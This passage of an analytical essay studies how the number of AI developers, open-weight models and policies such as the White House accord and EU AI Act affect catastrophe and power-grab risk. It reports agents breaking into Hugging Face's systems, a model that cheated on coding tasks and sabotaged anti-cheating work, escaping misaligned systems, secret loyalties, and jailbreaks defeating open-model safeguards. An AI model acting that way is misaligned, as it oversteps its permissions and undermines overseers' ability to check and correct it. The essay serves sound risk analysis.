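A small increase in recklessness is less likely to win the prize against nine competitors than against one. But the developer would lose its own life in a catastrophe however many others died, so as competitors are added, the temptation to be reckless shrinks faster than the deterrent. A lone developer has nobody to beat, so it chooses a safer level. Polborn's figures are also for the best equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which every developer is as reckless as possible, because one that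 became careful alone would only lose business.

The surprising result depends on two assumptions. One is that newcomers are no more eager to win than the existing developers. If there are five developers instead of two, but one of the newcomers values winning three times as much as the others, the risk at $\alpha = 3$ rises from 7% to 12%. A larger field is more likely to include a developer that eager.

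The other assumption is that all developers face the same unknown danger level. If a given amount of freedom is safe for one, it is safe for all, so a tenth developer doesn't add a tenth independent chance of disaster. If each system instead had its own danger level, and developers were exactly as careful as in the table, the total risk at $\alpha = 3$ would be about 13% with two developers and 21% with five. Developers might choose differently in that case, but the comparison shows how much of the good news depends on assuming that failures are perfectly correlated.

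Armstrong and colleagues leave out the followers' failures, and Polborn leaves out independent failures, so neither model captures the urn argument. Both models do show that competition can make developers accept risks they would otherwise reject, whether the condition is leading-actor or weakest-link. In both, the pressure is strongest when sacrificing a little safety brings a large advantage.

### How many projects there are now, and how long leads last

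Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

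These figures describe models, and a company's new model can overtake its own older one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models since September 2024, OpenAI's o1 follows its o1-mini, and its o3-pro follows its o3. So companies overtook one another fewer than 17 times.

A seven-week lead is also small, because the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, or about two points in seven weeks. Epoch's margins of error for the early models on its list are three to five points wide, so some changes of lead may only be measurement noise.

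The index covers only models that outsiders can test, and companies have their best systems for some time before that. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, a longer gap than the median stay at the top. Nobody outside the companies can therefore be sure who is ahead at a given moment, or by how much.

At least four American companies are near the front. On a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in autumn 2026 with 65 points. OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored above the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 47 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*). Meta's score suggests that a follower can return to near the front quickly, since by one conversion of Epoch's scores into time, Meta was more than a year and a half behind in February.

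Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap may be growing to nine months because the US government has tightened chip controls and American companies have made it harder to train models on their systems' outputs. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first part of 2026.

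Whether four projects or a dozen must succeed depends on the harm. For a threshold harm, a Chinese project seven months behind must also succeed, though at a later date. For an advantage harm, the seven-month lag may mean that it doesn't have to.

With leads this short, containment by the leader alone looks doubtful. Under the earlier inequality for a pivotal act, a leader has only about 11 weeks to plan and act if it is seven weeks ahead of a follower that needs a month to protect itself. Short leads make a power grab by one company less worrying, since its competitors would have comparable systems, but they do less to restrain a government, which might be able to take over several companies at once.

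### Whether the number will fall

Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier projects to fall. When they wrote in April 2025, the cost of training a frontier model was growing 2.5-fold each year, and they cite a forecast that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. High upfront costs and a low cost of serving each extra customer are typical of a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Governments might also merge projects to improve security or pool their computing power. The first project to automate AI research could also pull far ahead of the rest.

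They also list reasons to expect more projects, though they find these weaker. They count only four developers of the most expensive models to train between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty after that. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, so followers can often match frontier models a year or two later. Larger profits attract more companies, and thieves may spread the best models further.

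Hadshar and Davidson add that high costs alone don't lead to a single project. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two projects can split the market and still cover their costs. Competition law also works against monopolies, as long as governments enforce it.

The field hasn't shrunk so far, and investors are still funding newcomers. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that researchers founded 29 independent laboratories in two years and raised $23 billion. That averages about $0.8 billion each, less than the forecast cost of one large training run. Safe Superintelligence, with $8 billion, is an exception. Most of the others are more likely to supply ideas or be bought than to compete at the frontier.

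*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz 2026) treats the market's structure as unsettled and describes four possible futures, which depend on whether capable models become interchangeable and whether entering the market stays expensive. If models become interchangeable and entry becomes cheap, many companies catch up, and any harm with a weakest-link condition becomes harder to prevent. If the best models remain distinctly better and entry stays expensive, only the largest technology companies can compete. There are then few actors to constrain, but each is very powerful.

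Policy may also reduce the number of frontier projects. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports that critics of a slowdown in AI development told NPR it could entrench the largest companies while others are trying to catch up. That is a serious concern if the rules bind everybody or make it costly to enter the market. A slowdown that bound only the leading companies would instead give the others time to close the gap.

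### Whether leads will grow

The leader could pull away even if the number of projects stays the same. Davidson and colleagues cite a then-unpublished estimate by Davidson, who gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI can do all AI research, better software alone produces as much progress as three years at recent rates. In that case, a four-month lead would be equal to roughly the difference between GPT-2, which could barely keep to a topic, and ChatGPT. More or better chips would increase the lead further.

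On this estimate, progress would average nine times its recent speed. If the speed-up were steady, a project that automated its research seven weeks before anyone else would make as much progress in those weeks as recently took more than a year. The estimate is one researcher's judgement about something nobody has observed, and it leaves a 60% chance that software progress is slower than this.

The lead in time needn't grow, but the difference in capability becomes much larger. A follower that automates its research seven weeks after the leader may go through the same stages seven weeks later. The larger capability gap affects the two kinds of harm differently. The follower still becomes capable of a threshold harm seven weeks after the leader, but those seven weeks might be enough time for the leader to cause an advantage harm.

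The leading project could also turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. Davidson and colleagues suggest it might buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their training runs. If the leading project's AI were aligned, the project could use the same advantage to contain misaligned systems elsewhere, which would bring alignment close to a leading-actor condition. But the people who control the project might by then be the only ones able to seize power over a well-defended state. Preventing a power grab would then also depend mainly on that project, as it would if there were no others.

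## How open weights change the answer

Publishing a model's weights gives many more people a capable model without creating another frontier project. A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers, so it can monitor customers, ban some of them, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a company permanently gives up these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then use the model without being monitored.

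The computing power needed depends on the model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model in December 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* calls it unrealistic to run the equally large previous version locally. A company, a ministry or a well-funded criminal group can still rent the hardware. Individuals have to wait until a model that fits on a home computer matches today's frontier models, which takes a year or less according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

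Most of these new actors are harmless, but there are many of them. Suppose 10,000 groups can run a model capable of causing a disaster, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it to cause one. If nobody can contain them, the chance of the disaster is $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%. This is the same risk as in the earlier example with a leader and four followers, although each group here is 2,000 times less likely to fail than one of those followers. The calculation assumes that the groups act independently, which is more reasonable here than in the earlier example because the groups' intentions have less in common than the training methods of rival companies.

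### How far open models lag behind

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, found an average gap of four months over the first five months of 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the gap would be six months. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

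*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a different index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind, since Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Comparisons made only on release days therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are. On 3 December, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Older releases don't suggest a steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

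For dangerous capabilities, how far open models trail closed ones in the relevant skill matters more than how far they trail in general ability. In July 2026, AISI compared two leading Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models on hacking alone. It used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results are a poor guide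 to attacks on a well-protected target.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking seemed to be closing. But AISI warned that its results didn't predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that greatly improved on earlier ones in April 2026. Later tests suggest that catching up has since become harder. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

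Anthropic's researchers gave a more alarming assessment of the same model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that it could build complete attacks on software by itself, an ability Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview only five months earlier. Both assessments can be right if GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview but less of it.

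The true gap may be larger than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, possibly because developers can train their models on material resembling the public tests. Epoch's and Raschka's figures also leave out closed developers' unreleased models. Three to eight months therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the gap for models that the public can use, and open models are further behind the best unreleased ones.

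### Whether safeguards survive retraining

Open weights would add far fewer dangerous actors if a model's safeguards survived retraining, but the usual ones don't. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says people with access to the weights can often easily reverse this training. Attackers may not even need to retrain the model. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But according to The Decoder, AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

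A more promising idea is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after the main training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool.

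Filtering therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out. It helps most against people who lack the dangerous information, who are also the people a helpful model would assist most. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering should work better for biology than for hacking. A model can be useful to most people without knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it.

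Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro supports this suspicion. According to kv.by, the company removed cybersecurity data from both stages of training for the version it planned to publish. On Moonshot's own test, which uses recently discovered flaws in widely used software, the original version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the version for publication 81.0%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%. Removing the data took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The rest presumably came from better general programming and reasoning, which Moonshot didn't want to remove. The figures also don't show how hard it would be to restore the missing skills to the published version.

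*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what its gpt-oss model could do if all its safeguards failed. Before publishing the model in August 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. Even this copy did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields, though it was perhaps slightly more capable at biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

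This is a better test than checking whether the model refuses, since it measures what a determined user could get out of it. But if developers only ask whether a new model is much more dangerous than existing open ones, seven releases that are each 10% more dangerous than the last will nearly double the danger without any of them looking like a large step. Comparing each model with a fixed danger level avoids this problem. Even then, the test can only cover methods available at the time. People may later find ways to get more out of the same weights, which the developer can't take back.

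By 2026, some open-weight developers were at least delaying publication. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai waited for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Such a delay gives a few defenders a short head start, but it doesn't make the published model's safeguards harder to remove.

### When the lag only changes the date

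For a threshold harm, which needs a fixed level of capability, a six-month lag means open models become dangerous six months after the best closed ones. From then on, even perfect safeguards on closed models won't stop someone who can use an open model instead. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, made this point to alignment researchers in his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025): "for a lot of risks we're only as safe as the least safe model". He was thinking particularly of misuse, because people with bad intentions will look for the model that is easiest to misuse.

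Taken literally, Gleave's remark is too strong, since many unsafe models are too weak to do much damage. But he then says that developers need to secure every model that crosses an absolute threshold of dangerous capability. He adds that this threshold might rise as society becomes better prepared, but doesn't rise merely because someone releases a more capable model. With this qualification, his remark describes a weakest-link condition for harms that any model above the threshold could cause. It doesn't apply to attacks that depend on having better AI than the defenders.

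If open models will cross the threshold anyway, the best use of the lag may be to raise the threshold. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued for this in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). Only a few developers can afford to reach a new level of capability first, but reaching it then quickly becomes cheaper. Stopping everyone else would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and software. Toner calls the time before the capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments and companies should use it to make society harder to harm.

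Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But a defender then has to write a repair and get users to install it. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The developers could ship fixes sooner, which would protect users no matter who has the model.

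If the lag is four to seven months and an attack takes one month to prepare, the earlier inequality, $D < L + A$, gives defenders five to eight months. The Covid-19 vaccines took longer. Gleave expects defence to be the main answer to AI-assisted hacking but wants stronger safeguards against biological and similar weapons, because humans are "harder to patch than software".

Toner's argument is therefore strongest for harms that are serious but repairable, and for defences that don't depend on knowing the exact attack. For example, governments can stockpile protective equipment and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders before anyone knows which pathogen to expect. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe that a single release could cause and no available defence could limit, because the lag gives defenders time to prepare but may be too short for them to finish.

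The measured lag may also overstate how much time defenders have. It starts when a closed model is publicly released, but many organisations that need protection can't use the model well or act on what it finds. Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*) that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Developers could give defenders more time by granting them access before the public release.

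### Whether open models help people resist a power grab

Advantage harms require an attacker to have more capability than its opponents, so a model that lags behind the frontier may be of little use. Suppose a group without official positions tries to overthrow a government that uses the best AI available. If the group's open model is six months behind, the government can use better systems to find the group's plans and block its attacks. Publishing the weights means the group might attempt a takeover, but perhaps it still couldn't succeed.

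The greater danger might come from people inside the government or a leading AI company, who already have the best systems. Open weights could help others defend against them. If everyone depended on closed models, usurpers who controlled the developers could cut off their opponents' access or secretly change how the models behave for those opponents. Controlling the developers would not let them switch off an open model running on a computer that belongs to a court, a newspaper or a regional government. Gleave counts avoiding the concentration of power among the benefits of having many developers, even though he worries about the least safe model.

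Hugging Face, which hosts open models, benefited from this independence when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. It asked closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards made them refuse, according to @IT. So it used an open model, GLM-5.2, instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos called this overstated. The case shows that a defender can need a model that no outside company can stop it from using, and opponents of a coup might need one even more. It doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

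Groups with access to the same model can still differ in capability, because capability also depends on how many copies a group can run. Suppose that a tenfold increase in computing power adds as much capability as a model one level higher, and that plotters have a level 5 model and 100 times as much computing power as their opponents. The table shows the plotters' lead depending on which model their opponents have.

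| Opponents' model | Plotters' lead |
| --- | --- |
| Level 0 (no useful AI) | 7 levels |
| Level 4 (an open model one level behind) | 3 levels |
| Level 5 (the same model as the plotters) | 2 levels |

With these invented numbers, the open model removes more than half of the plotters' lead. If a coup needs a lead of four levels, the open model prevents it. If one level is enough, even publishing the frontier model wouldn't prevent it, because the plotters would still have more computing power. That advantage matters most when people use AI to run large numbers of drones or watch a whole population, and less when one good result protects everybody, such as proof that an order is forged or that a widely used system has a secret loyalty.

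A lag that is tolerable today could also come to mean a much larger gap in capability. If automated AI research speeds up progress as much as Davidson thinks possible, an open model four months behind the leading model would be about as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. Open models would then lose most of their value as a counterweight just when the leading project became most able to seize power. The project's developer could prevent this by continuing to publish its latest model, but a developer planning a power grab would have a strong reason to stop.

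The supply of good open models depends on a few companies that could stop releasing them for ordinary commercial reasons. Meta did so when it followed its open Llama models with the closed Muse Spark. @IT reports, citing the research firm RedMonk, that almost all of the largest and best open models in 2026 came from China. These models could therefore help Americans resist a power grab in Washington, but only as long as Chinese developers and their government allow publication. An open model could also contain a secret loyalty to someone in its home country. Outsiders can examine its weights, which they can't do with a closed model, but they might still miss a well-hidden loyalty.

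The counterweight argument also assumes that the state under attack has frontier AI, which most states lack. In a country whose army and courts use little AI, plotters with an open model may already have the advantage they need, and the coup then behaves like a threshold harm. A president who wants to stay in power illegally doesn't have to defeat the army, and he could use open models to do the work of officials who refuse to falsify records or spy on opponents. If he relied on a foreign company's closed model, the company could notice what he was doing and end his access, but nobody can withdraw an open model from him.

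Open weights could therefore make coups in weaker states more common while making it harder for one group to gain control of the whole world. Someone who counts every coup might conclude that publishing weights makes power grabs more likely, while someone concerned only with permanent global control might conclude the opposite, even if they agree on the facts. Both effects are uncertain, since nobody has yet tested how well a state can resist a coup carried out mainly by AI.

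### What happens to an aligned model after publication

If a developer publishes the weights of a well-aligned model, others who use it avoid much of the alignment tax, which helps with the adoption problem described earlier. Open weights also help researchers look for better methods. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. If any one group's discovery could solve a technical problem, it should help to have more researchers able to work on it.

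But users can modify the model. If someone retrains it to help with a bank robbery and it does what that person intends, the danger is misuse rather than misalignment.

Users can also damage a model's alignment by accident. Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can lead it to behave badly in others. Gleave describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, then sabotaged work that would have made such cheating harder. A company that retrained an open model to write better software could cause the same problem without knowing it. Most companies that adapt models have much less experience than Anthropic in looking for hidden misalignment.

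A leader would find systems built from open models harder to contain than those of a few known competitors. Developers were able to shut down their own agents in the 2026 incidents, but nobody has that control over every copy of an open model. If 10,000 groups retrained an open model and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a misaligned system that would cause a disaster unless contained, containment would have to work 99% of the time to reduce the risk of disaster to about 1%.

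Whether the leader can achieve this depends on the harm. A misaligned system built from an open model would start with older capabilities and probably little computing power, so it would have trouble taking over a world defended by better, aligned systems. An aligned leader might therefore still be enough to prevent a takeover. But a pathogen can be dangerous even if the system that helped design it is six months out of date. Filtering the training data may help prevent such designs, since a system can't easily use knowledge it doesn't have, whatever its goals.

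The developer may also find a flaw in the model's alignment after releasing the model. A company with a closed model can replace it for every customer, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. The developer of an open model can release a repaired version, but users have to choose to install it, and those who like what the faulty model does for them may keep it.

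## Matching measures to the condition and checking whom they cover

A measure against misalignment or power grabs is useful only if it reaches the actors whose success decides the outcome. Under a leading-actor condition, it has to reach whoever is likely to lead. Under a weakest-link condition, it mainly has to reach the actor most likely to fail, who may be the one its backers can influence least.

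### Where extra effort counts

If only the leader's success matters, effort should go into improving its chance of success and protecting its lead. Because the lead changes often, it makes sense to weight each company by its chance of leading when systems become dangerous. If four companies' chances of leading are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, raising one company's chance of aligning its system by ten percentage points lowers the overall risk by four points if that company is the most likely leader and by one point if it is the least likely.

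Security against theft and controls on the chips that followers can buy help to protect a lead, but a lead only gives the leader time. A leader that is three months ahead gains nothing in safety if it uses all three months to make its next model more capable.

In a pure weakest-link problem like the island's, raising any dyke except the lowest achieves nothing. The same is nearly true when failure is random. If actor $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, and there is no containment, cutting $p_i$ by $\delta$ lowers the risk by $\delta\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$. The product is the probability that every other actor succeeds, since one actor's improvement makes no difference if another fails.

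Suppose four careful developers each have an independent 1% chance of failure and a careless one has a 40% chance. The risk that at least one fails is 42.4%. If one unit of effort halves any developer's chance of failure, using it on a careful developer lowers the risk to 42.1%, while using it on the careless one lowers it to 23.2%. Even making all four careful developers perfect would leave a risk of 40%. The careful developers have little room to improve, and their improvements don't help if the careless one fails anyway.

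There are three ways to do better. The first is to pay, help or persuade the careless developer to be safer, the second is to impose a rule on everyone, and the third is to change the condition by building defences. A defence that stops half of the careless developer's failures also lowers the risk to 23.2%, and it doesn't need that developer's cooperation. Careful developers can therefore still help a lot with a weakest-link problem if they work on defences, or on methods cheap enough for the careless developer to use, instead of making their own systems slightly safer.

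Help and persuasion are unlikely to stop somebody who wants to seize power, so the remaining options are rules and defences. *Extreme power concentration*, a career-advice profile from 80,000 Hours, suggests some that would work no matter who tried to seize power, such as training AI systems to obey the law and checking them for secret loyalties.

### How to check coverage

To check whom a measure covers, an analyst can list the actors able to cause the harm, with the date each becomes able to, and then list the actors the measure binds. Actors who appear only on the first list are not covered. For those on both lists, the analyst still needs to ask whether the measure would really stop them from causing this particular harm.

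How much a gap in coverage matters depends on the condition. In the earlier example, the leader had a 10% chance of failing and each of four followers had a 20% chance. Suppose a measure binds the leader and three followers so well that they can't fail. The remaining risk is 20% if nobody can contain the fourth follower, and zero if the leader always can. Describing the measure as covering 80% of the developers would be misleading without saying which case applies.

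### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI. The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although governments might later turn parts of it into law. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

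The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. A separate government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, should report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, going by the 120-day deadline in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

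If alignment has a leading-actor condition, the accord covers almost exactly the right companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose models outscored the best Chinese one in autumn 2026, all signed. But a company that finds the controls too slow can loosen them without breaking any law, and several of these companies have already weakened their own promises to pause. Companies are most likely to keep the commitments they would have met without the accord.

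For a threshold harm such as an engineered pathogen, the gap is much larger. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the signing but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times, and Amazon publishes the best American open model. Neither the Chinese developers of stronger open models nor the people who download those models are parties. Nvidia's signature doesn't change this, because the commitments cover the models a signatory develops or deploys, not the customers who buy its chips.

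The accord does even less about power grabs. Its controls are meant for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for models that break into other systems. An auditor with access to a model's training might come across a secret loyalty, but the company chooses the auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. That is a weak check on an executive who controls the board, such as Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes at Meta. The accord also places no limits on the president who signed it.

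### Illinois and the European Union

Legislation can bind companies that would rather not take part. Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits of AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue, starting in 2028. The law covers the large American companies that stayed out of the accord. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sold anything.

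The timing of the audits is also a problem. Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to eight months, so anyone will probably be able to download a model as capable as today's best before the first audit is due. After that, at the pace since 2024, the lead would change hands about seven times between one audit and the next.

The EU AI Act covers more actors, because its duties for general-purpose models apply to any developer that offers one in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The developer then has to test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to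 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fixed computing-power threshold becomes a worse indicator of danger over time. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take $10^{25}$ in a little over two years. After that, a developer could reach it without crossing the $10^{25}$ threshold. The Commission can designate models below the threshold individually, but it has to find them first.

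| Actor | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 audits | EU AI Act's model duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Yes, voluntarily | From 2028 | For models offered in the EU |
| Amazon, Microsoft | No | From 2028 | For models offered in the EU |
| A rich laboratory with little revenue | No | No | Once it offers a large enough model in the EU |
| Chinese developers | No | Only above the revenue limit, and hard to enforce | For models offered in the EU, but hard to enforce |
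| People running downloaded models | No | No | Rarely |
| Heads of state and armed forces | No | No | No |

The bottom two rows are the most worrying. Once open models are capable enough, people running downloaded models will be the largest group able to cause a threshold harm. Heads of state and military commanders are among the people in a position to attempt a power grab.

Blomquist and colleagues point out that rules on nuclear safety, aviation and food began nationally or locally, often after an accident, and only later became international. They think AI safety could follow the same path, which would let governments use the powers they already have. This is a good reason not to dismiss a state law for covering only part of the problem. But the approach is much less reassuring for harms where the first accident might be irreversible. The nuclear industry could learn from the accident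 at Three Mile Island because it did limited damage.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

Only governments can reach most of the actors that these measures miss, and the American and Chinese governments have authority over nearly all the developers at or near the frontier. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the talks to begin by November. Before a summit in Shenzhen that month, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents.

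Trump and Xi Jinping met there for an hour on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that day that the two sides still had to settle how the incident channel would work. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, while Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, with their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech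 disputes linger*).

So the dialogue involves the right governments but doesn't yet oblige any developer to do anything. The incident channel could become useful sooner than a treaty. If a misaligned system escaped from a Chinese company, an early warning would give American companies and agencies time to protect their computers, which would improve the chance of containing it. Such a warning requires the Chinese government to learn of the escape quickly and to be willing to admit it to a rival.

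The understanding on military AI reduces the danger that machines start or escalate a war. It does almost nothing to prevent a coup, because the human who stays involved could be the one planning it. Requiring several officials to approve an order would help more, but neither president has an obvious reason to propose limits on presidential power.

### Limiting the spread of dangerous AI without creating a new ruler

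Many measures shift power from one potential usurper to another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight, which could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. A longer lead has a similar drawback, because it strengthens whoever controls the leading project.

The conflict is sharpest for measures against the spread of dangerous models. Some people argue that some concentration of power is necessary because of weapons that are cheap to make and hard to defend against. If AI could design such weapons, somebody would have to stop most people from having it. Enforcement would have to become more intrusive as training costs fell, and the enforcer would have to be too strong for anyone to deter with threats. On this view, the enforcer could not let any rival have AI as powerful as its own.

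Supporters of this argument don't think the alternatives are enough on their own. Defences would have to work against every weapon that AI could easily design, such as "mirror life", artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Deterrence has worked for nuclear weapons partly because few states have them, and it would fail among thousands of groups, some of them willing to die. Controls on materials could require inspectors to watch every laboratory in the world, which might take as much power as controlling the AI. Even if good defences were possible, people would need time to install them. Since nobody can take back a published model, somebody would have to restrict access until the defences were ready.

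The argument is strong if such weapons turn out to be possible and cheap, but nobody knows whether they will. It also doesn't settle how much power the enforcer needs. An alternative is to spread AI of similar strength among many groups while building up defences, though this would probably fail if one group were far ahead.

The 80,000 Hours profile accepts that concentrating power could reduce other risks, because a lone developer would have no competitor to race and fewer people could misuse dangerous technology. But it argues that a mixture of regulation, international coordination, better alignment methods and AI tools that help people reason might manage those risks without a dictatorship. It adds that the struggle to become the sole power could make everyone more reckless. Some measures also reduce both those risks and the risk of a power grab, such as audits that look for tampering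 with an AI system's goals, whether by a person or by another AI. The profile concludes that the overall effect of concentrating power on other risks is unclear.

The reply about recklessness seems the most convincing, because it concerns the period before anyone has won, when all the competitors still have dangerous systems. The reply about regulation is weaker than it looks, since regulation and treaties need enforcers too, but it does show that the enforcer need not own the best AI. An inspectorate with the right to enter data centres and shut down a training run has a lot of power, but much less than a government or company that alone controls superintelligent systems.

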